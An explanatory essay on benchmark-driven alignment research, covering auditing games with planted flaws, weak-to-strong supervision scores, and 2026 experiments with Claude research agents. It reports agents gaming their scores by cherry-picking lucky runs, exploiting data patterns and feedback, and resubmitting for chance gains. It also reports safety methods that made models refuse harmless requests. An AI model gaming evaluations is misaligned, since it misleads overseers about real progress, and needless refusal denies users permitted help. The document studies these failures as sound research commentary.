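Some alignment researchers want their field to agree on benchmarks and treat higher scores as progress, much as speech researchers did in the 1980s. Others think this would steer people away from the new ideas the field needs most. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant because both had AI agents do alignment research by trying to raise a score. The agents raised the scores quickly and cheaply, but whether their methods worked elsewhere depended partly on how people had designed the score.

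### The case for scores

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants researchers to take up a new problem should first build a benchmark for it. Its main author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create MMLU and directs the Center, a non-profit research organisation.

Much of the essay is practical advice. A benchmark should have a known floor and ceiling and enough questions to detect a 1% improvement, which usually means a few thousand. Strangers should be able to run its code without much training. Current models should score badly on it, or researchers will assume there is little left to do. Hendrycks thinks a serious weakness on one point can make a benchmark fail even if it does well on all the others. If a benchmark had an 80% chance of meeting each of six such requirements, and the chances were independent, it would have only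 a 26% chance of meeting all six.

Some of the advice fits interpretability and value clarification badly. Hendrycks wants one overall number, because researchers won't remember a dozen, but SAEBench deliberately reports its eight measures without averaging them. He also advises against using people as judges, because they are expensive and because he takes the need for them as a sign that nobody has worked out what good performance is. By that standard, value clarification is not ready for a benchmark. That may be right, but then the Center for AI Safety's way of attracting researchers won't work for it. The Center also accepts that researchers can game any benchmark, and that solving one doesn't solve the underlying problem.

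Even a feasible safety benchmark may not appear soon, because building one can take months. According to an estimate in the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the model in Anthropic's first auditing game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, though another of similar quality might now take 1.5 to 3. This is a reason for funders to pay for safety benchmarks directly, as DARPA paid for speech data.

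That essay, which Samuel Marks wrote in 2025, proposes one score in particular. Marks observes that researchers elsewhere in machine learning know what they are trying to improve. People who design networks want lower prediction error for a given amount of computing, and performance engineers want more speed. Alignment researchers have no such answer. If they stop a model from cheating on its tests but it still flatters its users, they may not agree on whether they have made progress on alignment or just removed one fault. Marks lists four costs of this uncertainty:

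- New researchers don't know what to work on, so the field is hard to expand.
- Nobody can tell which lines of research are paying off and deserve more investment.
- The field defers to a few prominent people, who have limited time, disagree with one another and may be wrong.
- Researchers can't easily tell whether a project is going well, and often find out only from how people receive the finished paper.

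Marks would judge auditing tools by how much they help an AI agent find a flaw that researchers have hidden in a model. For example, some tools compare two versions of a model and describe what has changed, and the researchers who build them usually check whether the descriptions look right. Marks would instead give such a tool to an auditing agent and count how often the agent discovers that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave more generally. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts without the tool and 35 of 100 with it, the tool adds 15 percentage points, which researchers can compare with the result for a different kind of tool.

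He claims only that this score has "the right shape" to measure progress. At the time, there was just one good test model for open-ended audits. He wanted many more, and expected testers to keep replacing them as AI systems changed. He also describes how researchers can spoil the test by accident. An auditing agent that suspects the right flaw can usually confirm it easily, so a researcher who knows the flaw may write instructions that nudge the agent towards it.

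### Can old measures score new ideas?

Richard Ngo, a co-author of *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. In his view, great science introduces new concepts that nobody can compare with the old ones on a numerical scale. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. A naturalist would have needed most of Darwin's theory to predict which biological puzzles evolution would explain. Ngo also thinks alignment is such a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers have pursued scores instead of deep explanations of how their systems think. He therefore sees copying their methods as a step backwards.

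Ngo regards the four drawbacks Marks describes as signs of a healthy young science. Ngo thinks new researchers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing and a metric would give them false confidence. Arguments about which research is succeeding reflect how little anyone knows, and judging research is the most important skill a scientist can learn. Fields that advance quickly are hard to join because their concepts have diverged from the ones outsiders use. Scientists can tell from their experiments whether a project is working, so they don't need their colleagues' approval to know. Ngo concludes that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

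Marks answered that a good way to prove an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. Physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but thought the same was true of any badly chosen problem, whether or not it is scored. He then asked whether Ngo thought that auditing success is a bad metric, that nobody can yet devise a good one for alignment, or that metrics always do harm. Marks doubted that Ngo held the last view, and Ngo had made no specific criticism of auditing. So they still differ mainly on whether anyone understands alignment well enough to write a useful score for it.

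The history of speech recognition counts against the general form of Ngo's claim. Linguists' rules and hidden Markov models reflected very different ideas of how a program should recognise speech, but researchers compared them by word error rate because both sides wanted accurate transcripts. A score can stay useful when a field's concepts change if it measures a result that people on both sides want. Auditing success meets this condition to some extent, because any kind of tool can help to find a flaw. Reconstruction accuracy, the usual score for sparse autoencoders, meets it much less, because it matters only to people who already think autoencoder features are the right way to describe a model.

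The test models, however, reflect one idea of misalignment, a particular habit that somebody planted. If dangerous models are different, an agent could find every planted flaw and still miss the danger. One commenter on Marks's essay pointed out that current models are poor at keeping secrets, so ordinary questioning works very well on them. It may not work on the systems that worry people most.

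*AuditBench*, which Marks co-wrote with Sheshadri and others in early 2026, measures his score on 56 models instead of one. On the easiest type of model, five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Whether interpretability seemed to help or hinder auditors therefore depended on the models tested.

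*AuditBench* also gives Marks some support. Another commenter had argued that auditing agents add little, because researchers can usually see whether a tool is useful. But in *AuditBench*, tools that surfaced relevant evidence often failed to help the agent. For example, agents given summaries of earlier automated tests questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to follow up suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that the other agents found. A researcher who only read the summaries could easily have thought them helpful.

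### Ideas whose value appears later

In a position paper for ICML 2026, Lotfi and colleagues extend the argument to machine learning as a whole. They borrow the biological term exaptation, meaning a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Bones that once worked the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Researchers reuse ideas in a similar way, but only if somebody keeps the ideas alive in the meantime. When reviewers and funders care mainly about current scores, ideas that score badly may disappear before anyone finds the right use for them. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax".

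Their best example is backpropagation, a method for training neural networks from their errors. Its mathematical core first appeared in a 1970 Finnish-language master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in a 1974 thesis while working on political forecasting. Machine learning researchers did not widely adopt the method until the 1980s. A benchmark for learning programs would not have led anyone to the thesis on rounding errors.

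Other examples are less convincing. Attention, a technique central to today's language models, came from work on machine translation, and AlphaFold's second version adapted it to proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit the variety of research communities in AI, but translation was among the first problems that DARPA organised around scores, so the idea came from one of the most benchmark-driven communities. They also cite the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to detect them. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

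A sceptic can object that nobody observes the ideas that died, and that every example in the paper eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues reply that people protect endangered species without knowing which ones will prove essential. They also point to evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they accept that industry and the cost of computing contributed. Their reply justifies protecting some unfashionable research, but a funder can't use it to decide how much, since Lotfi and colleagues have no estimate of what has been lost.

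Benchmarks have also contributed to great successes, including the neural networks behind today's AI. The paper responds that benchmarks selected the winning ideas, but that researchers had kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had lost interest. To the objection that companies already fund exploratory work, it replies that relying on them would let them choose the questions. It supports developing metrics for safety, but opposes using them to decide which research survives before anyone has shown that they track the real goals.

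Lotfi and colleagues propose changes to reviewing as well as longer funding. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list. Suppose it has two places and three papers:

| Paper | Novelty | Performance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Ranking by the average admits B and C, while separate rankings admit C and the unusual paper, A, but leave out B, which was good at both. The proposals also include drawing lots between submissions of similar quality, treating disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of a new idea, and creating venues for work that researchers can't yet compare with existing methods. Protected work would still have to meet some standard, such as rigour. It would get support for a limited time, and its results would be checked later.

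The paper says that if its argument is wrong, the only harm is some inefficiency. That seems too optimistic. Saliency maps looked convincing to researchers until Adebayo and colleagues tested them, and similar mistakes could last longer in a venue where nobody expects such tests.

### Does alignment lack ground truth?

Lotfi and colleagues think alignment needs different treatment because it raises a different kind of question. AI researchers used to ask whether machines could behave intelligently, and now they also ask whether machines can do so "such that" they are aligned, interpretable and safe. People have to work out through debate what counts as aligned or safe, whereas whether a photograph shows a bird is a fact about the world.

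The contrast fits value clarification well, but some alignment problems have answers as definite as ImageNet's.

| Problem | What researchers know in a test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden behaviour | Which behaviour they planted | Whether accidental flaws are as easy to find |
| Preventing sabotage by a model | Whether the sabotage succeeded | Whether real sabotage would look similar |
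| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | The correct labels, which the teacher lacks | Whether people make the same kinds of mistakes as the teacher |
| Value clarification | What people say now | What they would say on reflection |

Calling an AI model's secret loyalty to a foreign government a flaw is a judgement, but hardly anyone disputes it, and whether an auditor found the loyalty is a matter of fact. Image recognition also requires judgement, as the people who relabelled ImageNet found when they had to classify toy guns. The contrast between judgement and fact therefore separates individual problems better than it separates alignment from the rest of AI.

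A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Decades of use have given researchers some confidence that a better score on a capability benchmark is associated with real progress. They have much less evidence of this for alignment tests, and an answer key doesn't provide that evidence, because it only makes the scoring reliable.

### Nine agents and one score

Training a strong model with a weak teacher is a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It has a convenient score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

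PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels instead. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a result of 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.23. A result of 79.4% recovers 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97.

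*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared human researchers with AI agents by their "performance gap recovered" (PGR). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent for each hour of work.

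Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked. Both models were small, so a training run took less than two hours. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas. They reached a PGR almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

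The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, and they were tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. Some of the agents' ideas were unfamiliar. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.75, kept only half of the training examples, favouring those that the teacher had labelled the same way as examples with similar internal activity in the strong model.

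The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained many versions that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. Others exploited patterns in the data or inferred answers from the feedback they received. On a coding task, the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents tested the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

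Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to avoid this kind of unlimited exact feedback. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions stopped the gaming only if it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. They acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the development process. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, and results on new data are better evidence.

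Those results were mixed. The agents' best method, with its settings adjusted for the new tasks, reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

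The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's opinion. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. The technical report gives this method a PGR of 0.78, well below the best, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective, so the test doesn't show that the agents' best method would have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions too crudely, but also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

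### Ten failures and several scores

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) uses a score designed to be harder to raise with a narrow trick. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small open models, trying to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once for each fault. A method's score on one benchmark is how much of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

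Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and a separate AI monitor read the code before each run. The table shows the best method for each fault.

| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
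| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to users' mistaken beliefs | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents difficult conversations and another rates the worst behaviour in each. Petri is the most independent of these checks, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

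The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The methods they selected lowered scores on a test of following detailed instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but drops for all ten faults suggest that the models did become less useful.

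Two further experiments show how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. In the first, agents working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on one unseen benchmark, but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. In the second, three teams of agents worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each. Every team improved the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Many methods also raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests.

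The other experiment compared methods from different parts of the ranking, using Petri's scale from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked method therefore gave most of the benefit, and further gains on the benchmarks added little. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, because they audited only four methods for each of two faults. The benchmarks may have stopped tracking safety near the top of the ranking, or the small models may have had little room left to improve.

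They also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people made proposals. This overstates the difference, because only the agents could revise their methods. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

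The most ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, while Anthropic's own training also had other aims. The two versions may differ in ways the audit didn't cover. Anthropic says that nobody measured political bias, for example, and that the study did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

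### Are evaluations becoming the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues think the main obstacle in alignment research is increasingly designing evaluations that agents can't easily exploit, rather than finding and testing ideas. The August study supports this for problems that already have benchmarks. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results, so good ideas were not scarce. People still had to choose the benchmarks and inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each. Choosing several benchmarks instead of one helped the agents find methods that worked elsewhere.

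Neither study recorded how much time people spent on evaluations compared with other work. Slow experiments could become just as great an obstacle. If each method takes 30 minutes to train, one chip can train 48 methods a day. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same chip can test about two methods a week. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such faults for this reason.

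Agents might eventually design evaluations themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new fault into a full test. Someone would still have to notice the behaviour and decide that it was a fault. The system would also help little with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC offered prizes for, because people may be unable to supply reliable examples.

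Anthropic hopes that better methods for training strong models with weak teachers will eventually help AI systems judge research that has no clear score. Those methods would have to work reliably on new kinds of tasks, and the mixed results on code and Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents have not yet found any that do.

Wen and colleagues also hope that handing well-defined problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer ones. But easy, visible progress could instead draw still more money and attention to problems with scores. Neither study tracked what the researchers did with the time they saved. A laboratory could find out by recording how many hours its staff spend on problems without benchmarks before and after it adopts such agents.
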